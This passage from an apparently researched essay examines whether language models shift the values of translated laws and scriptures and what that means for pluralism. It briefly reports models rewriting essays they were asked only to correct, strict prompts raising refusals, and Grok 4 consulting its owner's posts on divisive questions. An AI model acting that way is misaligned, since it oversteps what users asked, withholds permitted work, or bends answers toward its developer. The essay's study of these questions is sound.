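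Some losses in translation probably don't come from post-training. In *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o predicted votes in the European Parliament from speeches. It was right 84.2 percent of the time with the original speeches, 78.1 percent with its own translations and 75.8 percent with translations by T5, a 2019 model that never had a chatbot's post-training. T5's translations lost at least as many clues to the speaker's position as GPT-4o's did.

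A model without post-training tends to continue a text instead of translating it, as GPT-3 did in the study of changed values. Anyone who repeats the before-and-after test on laws should therefore give both versions of the model the same few worked examples instead of an instruction.

### Simplification and gaps between languages

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of asking for a simpler text, and that effect may also depend on post-training. The figures below are invented, and each is the percentage of clauses weakened minus the percentage strengthened.

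| | Fidelity prompt | Simplification prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 1 | 3 |
| After post-training | 2 | 11 |

Here the request to simplify adds two points before post-training and nine points after it. Someone who tested only the finished model would attribute all nine points to the prompt, although seven of them appear only when the prompt is combined with post-training. Human simplifications of the same clauses would show how much of the remaining loss is inherent in the task of simplifying.

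Sometimes the target language forces a change. *Translate With Care* (2025) used 3,950 difficult passages to test translation from six genderless languages into languages that, like English, mark gender mainly in pronouns. All the models struggled, and they left out up to 32 percent of the text in sentences where they had to infer the gender. A target language that requires a choice between "he" and "she" doesn't require the model to leave text out. Human translations help to distinguish changes forced by the language from the model's own errors. If competent translators make the same change as the model, the languages are probably the cause, but if they find a way to avoid it, the model is at fault.

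### Values by prompt language

Other studies ask models for their own opinions. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave four models a questionnaire on moral foundations 100 times in each of eight languages. Scores depended on the language, the model and the combination of the two. GPT-4o-mini, for example, averaged 2.6 out of 5 on equality in English, French, Spanish and Russian, and 3.1 in Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Chinese. Aksoy concludes that the models do not impose English norms on other languages. But most differences between English and another language were not significant, as one would also expect if English norms had spread.

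Later work also found mixed results. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) presented dilemmas about Chinese social values in six languages, and the same dilemma often led to different choices, depending on the model. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared English with Chinese prompts and found a few significant differences for GPT and DeepSeek models but none on most dimensions.

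*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) largely avoided the problem of badly translated questions by using the Swiss government's official texts on 48 referendums, which exist in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 voted consistently across the four languages 98 percent of the time, while Mistral Large did so 50 percent of the time. GPT-5.4's German answers also matched the real result in 97.9 percent of the referendums, so it may have remembered the results.

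Models' moral judgments also differ from people's. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models to rate how wrong various acts were and compared the ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. On average, the models judged harm, unfairness and restrictions on liberty more harshly than people did, and disloyalty, disobedience and impurity more leniently. More capable models were further from the human average. Kirgis suspects that post-training is the cause but notes that the study can't identify which stage of training is responsible.

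Such comparisons are fragile. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put World Values Survey questions to four small models and measured the average squared distance from human answers. With random sampling and reasoning before each answer, a Mistral model was 0.022 from the American average. When the software always chose the most likely word, the distance rose to 0.188. That increase is larger than the distance between Germans and Iranians, which is 0.069. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports a stable core of values in advanced models. This may be right for newer systems, but a study that relies on survey scores should still show that they remain similar when the settings change.

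### From survey answers to translations

A model can show a strong tendency when answering a questionnaire, where it has to supply an opinion, and none when translating, where the source text already determines the content. Similarly, a secular translator can produce an accurate prayer book.

Survey answers don't even reliably predict other opinions. The models in Barmettler's study agreed with the Social Democrats four percentage points more than with the Centre party on a Swiss political questionnaire, but on the referendums they agreed with the Centre 22 points more. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes, although eight models are too few to rule out a relationship, and the models' memory of past results could have pulled their votes toward the center. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites other studies in which models' stated values differed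 from their choices.

A direct test would give the same models a survey and a set of clauses to translate, then check whether the models whose survey answers give loyalty the least weight also weaken duties of loyalty the most. A stronger test would change the values within one model. Yu and colleagues shifted models' moral judgments by adjusting the models' internal states along a direction associated with a moral foundation. If the same adjustment left translations unchanged, that would be good evidence that a model's moral judgments on that foundation don't affect how it translates. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026), which uses collections of text labeled by moral foundation, concludes that moral meaning survives machine translation, which gives some reason for optimism.

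### Fidelity instructions

Practitioners can try a better prompt first, since it takes only one sentence to write. They should test it on the clauses that drifted and count the changes in each direction. A prompt that reduces weakened clauses from 20 to 10 and strengthened ones from 10 to 5 halves the drift, but weakened clauses are still twice as common as strengthened ones.

The *ETHICA-MT* benchmark tested whether models can follow a stated translation ethic. *Revisiting the notions of translation ethics in Saudi Arabia* lists three such ethics proposed by Andrew Chesterman: representation (being true to the source), service (meeting the client's needs) and communication (helping the parties understand each other). These can conflict. For example, a faithful translation of a blunt threat in a treaty negotiation may end the talks. The benchmark covers such conflicts in six languages. Models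 mostly chose faithful representation by default and varied in how well they could follow a different ethic when told to.

This default suits statutes and scriptures, but it means that an instruction to be faithful may add little. The default also doesn't show that the models' translations are faithful. The researchers found it difficult to judge, automatically or by hand, which ethic a translation followed.

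Models can also ignore instructions, as when they rewrote essays that they were asked only to correct. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, telling models to reason in the language of the task worked less than 1 percent of the time. Specialized translation models may follow instructions even less reliably. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) tested instructions about formality, gender and length on two sizes of Llama 3, and found that training for translation weakened compliance even when the researchers tried to preserve the models' general abilities. A strict prompt also can't supply a word that the target language lacks, and it can increase refusals.

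### Glossaries

A glossary specifies how chosen terms should be translated, and its effects have been measured better than those of any other remedy here. *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation* (Dahan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on translating research papers and talks from English into French, with and without glossary entries in the prompt. "Accuracy" below is the share of terms that match the glossary. "Variation kept" is how often an abbreviation, short form or near-synonym in the source has a suitable counterpart in the translation.

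| | Accuracy | Variation kept |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, no glossary | 78.9 | 72.9 |
| Papers, glossary | 87.6 | 68.2 |
| Papers, human translators | 81.5 | 66.1 |
| Talks, no glossary | 71.8 | 78.9 |
| Talks, glossary | 84.2 | 79.2 |
| Talks, human translators | 72.3 | 86.7 |

The model figures are averages over the four models. Every model's accuracy rose above that of the human translators. The study concludes that glossaries suppress valid variation, but its figures support this only for the papers, where all four models lost some variation. For the talks, two lost variation and two gained it.

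Whether a term's translation should vary depends on the text. In a statute, a change of term usually signals a change of meaning, so it helps to give each term one fixed translation. A scripture may use one word in several senses, and a fixed translation would be wrong for some of them. *It Takes Two* (Jaswal, 2025) found that letting a model adapt glossary terms to the context gave better translations than strictly enforcing them.

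*Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task* (2025) reports that correct glossaries consistently improved both quality and term accuracy in an annual competition, but that translations of whole financial documents still fell short. Hauksdóttir and Steingrímsson (2025) ran the test closest to law, checking terms in official European Economic Area documents translated from English into Icelandic. The system that handled these terms best did not score very high on general translation, so an agency should test systems on its own vocabulary before choosing one.

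Someone with subject knowledge has to write the glossary, and their interpretation then applies to every document. An entry that translates *kāwanatanga* as "sovereignty" would make the output consistent but would also settle the dispute over the Treaty of Waitangi in the Crown's favor. Glossaries also don't prevent a model from dropping an exception or changing a duty expressed through grammar.

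### Context, alternatives and notes

The next three remedies are sensible, but their effect on drift in normative texts is largely unmeasured.

Giving the model the whole statute lets it find definitions, but it may also lose track of more in a longer input. Commentary can explain an archaic word, but it also introduces the commentator's views. A practitioner can check for this influence by having the model translate a passage three times, once without commentary and once with each of two rival commentaries. If the translation of a term changes, readers need to know that the term can be translated in more than one way.

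Asking for several renderings makes such choices visible, but gives the reader more to read. The renderings may all lean the same way, even if they come from different companies' models. Barmettler found that models' questionnaire answers were more alike (92.3 percent agreement on average) than those of Swiss politicians from the same party (88.6 percent). Their translations may not be as similar, but it would be unwise to treat five models as five independent translators. Asking for the reading of a named school or tradition should produce more useful differences than asking for "another version", if the model knows the tradition well.

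A note, such as one giving both readings of Isaiah 7:14, takes up less space than a second translation. To test whether a model flags the right terms, experts can list disputed and undisputed words, then count the disputed words it misses and the undisputed words it flags. If a model flags every tenth word, readers will stop looking at the notes.

### Automatic checks and expert review

An automatic check has to detect changes in normative force. *LexFlip* (2026) tests for this by changing a word such as *doit* ("must") to *peut* ("may") in French legal sentences and leaving the rest unchanged. A score that barely drops after such a change is measuring wording and should not be used to approve a legal text.

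Checks for values need testing in each language. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.2's accuracy at judging values differed by 26 points between its best and worst languages when it had only definitions. A detailed scoring guide narrowed the gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 16 to 11 points. Claude Opus 4.6's gap was under 12 points with or without the guide. Even a gap of that size is enough to make a translation seem to lean toward different values when the check compares it with a source in another language.

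Checks are most useful for deciding which texts reviewers should read first. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the texts that pass, since Metzger and colleagues' audit of the Pali canon probably left dozens of major errors unread.

Expert review costs the most, at about $4.90 per passage in the English–Russian study of error marking, and more where few people know both the language and the law. Experts can correct a reversed duty, restore an exception and say when a disputed term needs a note. An office that translates many texts can also have its reviewers record on a shared form whether each correction restored a duty, a permission or a right, and who held it. A few hundred corrections would be enough to test whether the errors lean in one direction, even if the lean is too small for any single reviewer to notice.

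## What systematic drift would mean for value pluralism

An office that records its reviewers' corrections can find a lean in its own translations, but most people who ask a chatbot about a law or a scripture have no reviewer. The worry for value pluralism is about those readers. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. Many people read normative texts only through language models.
2. A few models serve most of these people.
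3. Those models drift in the same direction.
4. Readers do not check the output against the source or another version.

Systematic drift would lead people to read distinct traditions as more alike than they are. For a pluralist, that would be a loss even if every rendering were defensible, because someone who thinks two traditions agree has no reason to weigh one against the other.

### Evidence for the premises

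Some evidence supports the first premise for scripture. ChatGPT received about 70 million requests about religion a week in the year to September 2026, and about 22 million of them concerned the meaning of religious texts, according to OpenAI figures in Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible*. The figures count requests rather than people, and someone who asks about a verse may also be reading the Bible itself. They therefore show that many people read scripture with a model's help, but not that they read it only that way. No similar count seems to exist for laws or constitutions, although some governments give readers official texts translated by AI.

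The second premise is plausible but poorly documented. *In God We Trust In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million in early 2026. That is a huge number for one product, but it doesn't establish ChatGPT's market share.

The findings on the third premise conflict. In May 2026, a consortium of four American universities tested current models with 150 questions on subjects such as grief, marriage and addiction. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that American adults expected religion to come up in 45 to 59 percent of answers, depending on the topic, but the models mentioned it in only 5 to 16 percent. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026), the paper behind these figures, found low rates in most models, with Grok 4.20 a notable exception. The researchers asked the adults specifically about religion, which may have brought it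 to mind and widened the gap.

A companion paper, *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026), asked models about converting from one religion to another and then swapped the two. The models were consistently more positive about some conversions than about the reverse. According to Axios, they favored Catholicism, the Baha'i faith and Sikhism over Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. The paper does not call this bias, because religions differ in how open they are to converts and how much they demand of them. Both papers are evidence of a shared direction in models' advice, not in their translations.

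Models' answers about Islamic law are evidence against a shared direction of drift. The four major Sunni schools recognize one another's rulings as valid even where they differ. Praying in congregation, for example, is a duty of each individual in the Hanbali school, a duty of the community as a whole in the Shafi'i school, and a recommendation in the Maliki school. Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues (2026), in *IslamicMMLU*, wrote 800 multiple-choice questions whose four options were each a different school's correct ruling. A model without a preference would choose each school about a quarter of the time. The 26 models they tested had varying preferences, so a Muslim who changed models might also change schools without knowing it. In *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025), GPT-4o was most often correct about the Hanafi school, while other models' accuracy was more even across schools.

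The multiple-choice format doesn't allow the answer "the schools differ", so it shows which answer a model favors when it has to choose, not how often the model would hide the disagreement in ordinary use. The translation results don't show drift in a common direction either. In the audit of the Pali canon, most of the passages with major errors had them in only one model's translation.

The fourth premise concerns how often readers check, which nobody seems to have measured. The Barna Group, an American firm that surveys religious belief, found that 94 percent of Protestant pastors, 83 percent of practicing Christians and 74 percent of American adults worry that AI could misinterpret Scripture (Christianity Daily, *94% of Pastors Worry AI May Misinterpret the Bible, Study Finds*). It also found that 48 percent of practicing Christians trust AI to help them grow spiritually (Christianity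 Daily, *Half of Practicing Christians Trust AI for Spiritual Growth*). Worry may lead people to check, but readers often use a model to translate a text because they can't read the original, so they can't compare the two.

### Drift in one direction and drift toward one point

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not quite follow, because the argument also requires texts to drift toward a common point. Two scriptures might sit at −0.6 and 0.2 on a scale from −1 (the community comes first) to 1 (the individual comes first). If a model shifts every text 0.2 toward the individual, they end up at −0.4 and 0.4, still 0.8 apart. Readers would misjudge both traditions but not the difference between them. If the model instead moves each text a quarter of the way toward 0.4, they end up at −0.35 and 0.25, only 0.6 apart.

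Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line to their chains of rewriting, and its slope, *s*, can show how much of the difference between texts remains. If a text's final score is *I* + *s* × its initial score, two texts that start a distance *d* apart finish |*s*| × *d* apart. An *s* of 1 means every text shifts by the same amount, and an *s* of 0.75 removes a quarter of the difference. No published study seems to have estimated *s* for a single translation of normative texts.

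Convergence also changes the role of the third premise. If a model pulls traditions together, someone who uses only that model will see them as too similar, whatever other models do. Agreement among models matters because users can't detect the drift by comparing models that all pull texts toward the same point. If two models pulled toward different points, their users would disagree about what a scripture says, and one of them might check the original.

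### Ambiguity collapse

Traditions can also lose their differences when individual words lose their ambiguity. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) introduce the term "ambiguity collapse" for this. They apply it to words with several distinct meanings, such as "harmful" (physically, emotionally or to a reputation), and to words with one meaning but a blurred boundary, such as "tall". They exclude words that have one clearly correct sense in context.

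They sort the harms into three levels. The last column of the table below applies each level to an invented case, in which a constitution calls for "reasonable measures" to protect customs and a model translates that phrase as "police protection".

| Level | What people lose | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The work of weighing meanings, the skills it builds, and a say in the result | Readers never ask whether protection should mean police, money or schools |
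| Output | Sight of the other readings, and of the value judgment behind the chosen one | The translation presents police protection as simply what the constitution requires |
| Ecosystem | Variety across a whole society, as one reading spreads and hardens | Textbooks and later models repeat "police protection" until few people know the clause was open |

People and institutions also routinely settle open terms, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues see three differences when a model does it. People put many kinds of questions to the same cheap, always available model, so any tendency it has operates at scale. People may also be more likely to treat its polished answer as final. Courts and medical bodies, by contrast, follow known procedures and give reasons that others can challenge. For example, the American judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping",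 the central question in an insurance dispute. ChatGPT's answer was yes, but other prompts produced the opposite answer with an equally tidy explanation.

The paper is a conceptual argument with illustrations and doesn't measure how often these harms occur. Parts of it are also hard to test. It cites an experiment in which models disagreed in 85 percent of scenarios about what "humanity's benefit" required, and treats the disagreement as a sign that the rule hides a value choice. It adds that agreement might have been more troubling, because it would suggest a false consensus. If both results support the theory, measuring agreement can't test it. Researchers can, however, test whether an output indicates that other readings exist.

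### Vague texts that people share

One of the ecosystem harms is "coalition fracture", in which a model fixes the meaning of a term whose openness to interpretation had let people cooperate. Diplomats draft treaty clauses with such terms so that states with different interests can sign.

Founding documents also contain phrases chosen because people with different values can accept them. The signatories of Israel's Declaration of Independence in 1948 disagreed about whether to mention God. They settled on *Tzur Yisrael*, "Rock of Israel", a biblical name for God that secular signatories could take to mean the strength of the people. Translating it as "Almighty God" accurately conveys what the religious signatories meant, but removes the reading that made the phrase acceptable to the secular ones.

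Communities that share a scripture can depend on its being open to more than one reading, even if it was not made vague on purpose. Catholics, Lutherans and Reformed Protestants all read out Jesus's words "This is my body", although they have disagreed for five centuries about whether to take "is" literally. James Moffatt's 1913 translation has "it means my body", which is clearer, but a Catholic could not accept it. A model asked to simplify the Gospel might well make the same change.

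Leaving a text open to different readings isn't always good for everyone who shares it. At Waitangi, the Crown and the rangatira signed a treaty that each side could understand in its own way, and the Crown later had the power to enforce its understanding. The Israeli signatories knew they disagreed, whereas most rangatira had only the Māori text. A pluralist can therefore object both to a translation that settles a known disagreement and to one that hides a disagreement nobody has noticed.

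There is little evidence on how models handle deliberate vagueness. GPT-3 seemed to preserve the values of United Nations documents better than those of national texts, but nobody checked whether it made their open-ended clauses more specific.

### How model-written arguments narrow debate

The best measurements of models converging come from opinion essays. In *Argument Collapse* (2026), Kim, Chang and colleagues collected 1,039 short essays written by people for 195 *New York Times* debates, and 448 longer ones from 61 *Boston Review* forums. Models from five companies (GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax) then wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions. Some prompts gave only the question, some asked for the most varied set of essays possible, and some supplied a human writer's main argument, background and tone.

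Another model extracted each essay's main argument and supporting arguments and judged which ones overlapped. An argument counted as unique if it did not substantially overlap with any other argument in a sample of the same size from the same group and debate. These are the results for the *New York Times* debates:

| | People | Models, question only | Models, asked for variety |
|---|---|---|---|
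| Main arguments that were unique | 65.3% | 3.4% | 45–82%, depending on the model |
| Supporting arguments that were unique, among essays with the same main argument | 41.0% | 9.1% | 22.9% |
| Essays that took a strong stance, in two-sided debates | 76.1% | 63.4% | 66.4% |

When asked only whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models answered that people should keep essential hygiene and give up the anxious pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers in a debate on the question argued something similar. Another wrote that religious purification rituals are a search for the sacred and not a neurosis. None of the models made that argument when given only the question, and only one did when asked for variety.

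The 3.4 percent figure exaggerates the contrast between models and people. For the question-only essays, Kim and colleagues compared individual human writers with one representative argument per model, which removes any variety among that model's essays. The human writers were invited contributors, and an editor planning a debate presumably looks for people who disagree. Essays by randomly chosen people would probably overlap more. The models' memory of old debates is a less likely explanation for the gap, because the gap remained in six recent forums, where 84.0 percent of human arguments and 35.6 percent of model arguments were unique.

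The study also suggests that post-training could cause convergence by pushing models toward common arguments. Two reward models, which learn to predict human preferences and can guide post-training, favored essays with common arguments over essays with unique ones in about two-thirds to three-quarters of debates. Because the models had no source text to follow, these rates have little bearing on translation. They are more relevant when a user asks what a verse or clause might mean.

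### Who gains the authority to settle meaning

A judge who interprets a word like "reasonable" signs the ruling, and the losing side can usually appeal. If millions of readers rely on a model's default interpretation instead, they may have nobody to appeal to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe this as a shift of power from publicly accountable interpreters to the companies that design and deploy models. Their starkest example is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which reporters found sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering divisive political questions.

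Most defaults probably come from people whose influence is less obvious. If Claude Opus 4.5's output often resembled Sujato's translation of the Pali canon because he lets anyone reuse it, then the translator with the most generous license gained some authority. Raters who prefer a clear answer to a hedged one would also gain some, without ever seeing the text.

A model that translates Romans 16:1 has to call Phoebe a deacon or a servant, unless it gives both, even though OpenAI, quoted by Christian Today, says AI "is not - and should not become - an arbiter of religious truth". In Islamic law, Abdelaal and colleagues point out that a follower of the Maliki school who receives Hanbali-leaning answers may adopt rulings that their own school does not endorse.

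RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) notes that clergy, texts and communities have traditionally mediated religious trust, and recommends that religious leaders help shape these tools. A developer who follows this advice would have to decide which leaders to consult. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that chatbots further complicate the question of "who speaks for Islam". Some believers will welcome a loss of clerical control, as many readers of the first vernacular Bibles did. For them, a model's defaults should be compared with those of the local cleric, who may be no easier to overrule.

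### Objections and replies

Human translators impose their values too, and readers have often had only one dominant version. English-speaking Protestants relied mainly on the King James Bible for centuries. A model's drift is therefore not bad merely because it exists, and studies need human baselines for comparison. But while the King James translators worked on the scripture of one tradition, a single model can translate the Bible, the Quran, the Pali canon and the constitution of Iraq, so the same drift can carry over from one tradition to another. The nearest precedent is perhaps *The Sacred Books of the East*, 50 volumes that Max Müller edited at Oxford from 1879, which gave Victorian readers many Asian scriptures in scholarly English. That series had many named translators, and later scholars could criticize and replace their work.

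A harder objection to answer is that even drifting translations widen access. If nobody has translated a text, the alternative to a drifting translation is usually no translation, and pluralism gains when more traditions are readable. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* makes the related argument that chatbots could lower linguistic, financial and institutional barriers to religious knowledge. In reply, Gur-Arieh and colleagues' work offers a warning that if later editions adopt a model's wording for a phrase with several layers of meaning, that interpretation may become canonical. This warning supports only a precaution. Publishers can reduce the risk by labeling a first machine translation as provisional and printing the original beside it.

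A model can also give several readings on request, and current models sometimes offer alternatives unasked. In Kim and colleagues' results, a typical model asked for variety recovered only 50 to 55 percent of the distinct main arguments that people had made. All five models together recovered 73.9 percent. They found nearly every argument that several people shared, but only 67.8 percent of those that one person made. A minority school's reading of a verse may be closer to an argument that only one person made.

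Between 40 and 52 percent of the varied arguments also matched nothing any human writer had said. A new argument may be welcome in a debate, but a reading that no community holds misinforms someone who asked what communities believe. Models may not know the rarer traditions well enough to avoid this. In *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), which covers seven schools of Islamic law, six of nine models accepted misleading assumptions about the law more than 40 percent of the time. Asking for alternatives also helps only readers who already suspect that a term is disputed.

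Some communities may want drift. The New Revised Standard Version of 1989 translates Paul's "brothers" as "brothers and sisters" where he addresses a whole congregation, and many churches chose it partly for such wording. Pluralism gives no reason to forbid this, because the churches chose the translation and its footnotes give the literal Greek, so readers who prefer "brothers" can see what changed. If a model makes the same change without being asked and without adding a note, readers don't get to choose the wording and aren't told that it changed. A measure of drift should therefore record the direction of the change and let the communities concerned judge whether it is acceptable.

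The last objection is to the evidence. Johnson and colleagues compared GPT-3's summaries with national averages from the World Values Survey, but a national average is a poor measure of a tradition. Catholicism spans many countries, Australians disagree about guns, and a survey of people alive today can't show how a school of law has read a text for centuries. The objection is correct, and it weakens claims that a model "Americanizes" a scripture. In her thesis, *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) argues that evaluations should report distributions instead of single verdicts, and proposes a benchmark that uses the spread of survey answers. That captures disagreement within a country but still groups people by country. For normative texts, researchers can avoid the problem by comparing a model's translations and summaries with readings that named communities accept.

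### What a pluralist measure would report

An accuracy score can't show whether one tradition's reading has displaced the others, because several readings may all be accurate. A better starting point is a pair of formulas in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field. For one disputed passage, let *H* be the set of readings that human communities support and *M* the set that the model gives:

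reading coverage = (readings in both *M* and *H*) / (readings in *H*)

validity = (readings in both *M* and *H*) / (readings in *M*)

Reading coverage is different from a summary's coverage, which is how much of the source the summary keeps. In this invented example, two models translate 100 disputed passages, and traditions A, B and C each have their own reading of every passage.

| | Model X | Model Y |
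|---|---|---|
| Passages with a defensible translation | 100 | 100 |
| Passages where A's reading appears | 90 | 80 |
| Passages where B's reading appears | 8 | 30 |
| Passages where C's reading appears | 2 | 30 |
| Passages that give two readings | 0 | 40 |
| Reading coverage | 33% | 47% |

Both models have perfect accuracy and validity. Yet someone who reads only Model X's translation would miss C's reading in 98 of the 100 passages. The separate counts matter more than the coverage figure, because a model that followed each tradition in a third of the passages would also score 33 percent. Its translation would switch between traditions from verse to verse, and members of all three might reject it. Researchers should also ask the model for a translation according to C and have C's own scholars judge the result. The passages would come from the test with disputed words.

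Researchers could also test the conclusion of the pluralism argument directly by estimating *s* from two sets of expert ratings. Experts would rate how far apart the traditions' texts are on a chosen value, first in the originals and then in the model's translations. Human translations of the same texts would provide the baseline, since human translators may also bring traditions closer together.

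Existing benchmarks of this kind cover opinions, not normative texts. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes several, including one that groups the opinions in real discussions and checks which groups a model's answer expresses. The results depend on what the judge is asked. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) found that one benchmark often favored one-sided answers because the judge had to decide whether the whole answer resembled a user's own view. The researchers instead asked the judge whether the answer contained that view. Moderation is also a poor substitute for breadth, since *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a study in which models that covered more viewpoints tended to score lower on political neutrality.

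Every number in such a report depends on who compiled the list of readings. If the compilers leave out a tradition, a model can omit that tradition's readings from every translation and still score 100 percent. In OpenAI's figures on religion, for example, the five religions that Christian Today lists account for 86 percent of the requests, and in *OpenAI's Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests* (2026), Tejeda y Moreno asks how the company recognizes and counts requests about modern Pagan practices. Researchers should publish the list with the names of the people who proposed and approved each reading, and let communities missing from it add their own.
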